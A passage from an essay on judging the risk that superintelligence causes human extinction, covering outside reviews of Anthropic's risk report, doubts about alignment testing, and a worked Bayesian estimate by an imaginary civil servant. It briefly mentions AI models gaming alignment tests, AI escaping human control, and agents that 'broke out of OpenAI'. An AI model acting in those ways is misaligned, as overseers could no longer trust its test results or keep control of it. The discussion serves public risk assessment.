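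Yudkowsky's supporters can say they expected this, since he has always held that the important problems appear only in much more powerful systems. His critics can say that an outside group looked for serious danger and judged the risk low. Neither side had predicted that the models of July 2026 would kill everyone, so the low risk hardly favours either. The weak safety case is slightly better evidence for the pessimists, because someone who expects alignment to go well would also expect companies to be able to show it by now. But failing to rule out misalignment is not the same as finding it, and even finding it would not show that a superintelligence would have deadly goals.

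The review is also partly testimony. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public can't fully check any of these conclusions.

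Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this is hard to fix. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that a model has learned to game the tests. Until that changes, readers will have to rely on people who have seen more than they have. One is Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR and warned in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that humanity "may not survive this transition" to AI smarter than any person. Because Benton has worked inside a leading AI company and Yudkowsky has not, his warning gives readers information that Yudkowsky's arguments don't. Benton is also much less certain than Yudkowsky.

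### A complete assessment

Maya, an imaginary civil servant with no background in AI, wants to estimate the probability that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. Her inputs are invented, except those that come from figures already given.

She starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, because most predictions of extinction deserve suspicion but a mind far beyond ours would be something new. She reads the arguments and the replies, and decides that together they double the odds. She multiplies by 1.2 for recent evidence about AI systems, including the METR reviews and the agents that broke out of OpenAI. She knows the reasons behind Yudkowsky's conversion, so for the conversion itself she multiplies by only 1.05. Her odds are now

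(1/9) × 2 × 1.2 × 1.05 = 0.28

which is a credence of about 22 per cent.

Maya doesn't fully trust her own reading, so she gives it half the weight. She gives 40 per cent to other researchers and takes 15 per cent as their estimate, midway between the medians of the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The last 10 per cent of the weight goes to Yudkowsky, whose 99 per cent becomes 91 after she halves its log-odds. She keeps his share small because his arguments have already influenced both her own reading and the other researchers. The result is

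0.5 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.91 ≈ 0.26

She then changes one input at a time. When she changes Yudkowsky's weight, she leaves the other two in the same proportion to each other.

| Input | Maya's value | Range she tries | Final credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 10 per cent | 2 to 30 per cent | 18 to 41 per cent |
| Weight on Yudkowsky | 10 per cent | 0 to 30 per cent | 19 to 40 per cent |
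| Likelihood ratio for the arguments | 2 | 1 to 5 | 21 to 36 per cent |
| Likelihood ratio for recent evidence | 1.2 | 0.8 to 2 | 23 to 31 per cent |
| Other researchers' estimate | 15 per cent | 5 to 25 per cent | 22 to 30 per cent |
| Likelihood ratio for the conversion | 1.05 | 1 to 1.5 | 26 to 29 per cent |
| Yudkowsky's corrected estimate | 91 per cent | 76 to 97 per cent | 25 to 27 per cent |

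Her starting credence affects the answer most, and the weight she gives Yudkowsky affects it almost as much. How she corrects for his overconfidence hardly matters at such a low weight. Garfinkel's rule gives one researcher among dozens very little weight, so it would put her near the bottom of the second row. Ngo's 30 per cent would put her at the top, or at about 28 per cent if she also halved the probability itself, as he does.

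Maya might reasonably report a credence of about a quarter, with a range of 20 to 40 per cent. Her full uncertainty is wider, from 3 per cent with every input at its lowest to 71 per cent with every input at its highest. Her estimate also assumes that someone will build superintelligence with present methods. If she sees a 70 per cent chance of that, her estimate of extinction by that route is 0.7 × 0.26, or about 18 per cent.

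Readers commonly make two errors with Yudkowsky, and Maya's sum shows how much each would change her present estimate of 26 per cent. Some readers dismiss his argument because he was wrong when he was young. If Maya ignored both him and his reasons, her estimate would fall to 13 per cent, though she would have found no flaw in anything he now argues. Others accept his conclusion because he once believed the opposite. That would raise her estimate to 91 per cent or higher, although his change of mind accounts for less than half a percentage point of her 26.
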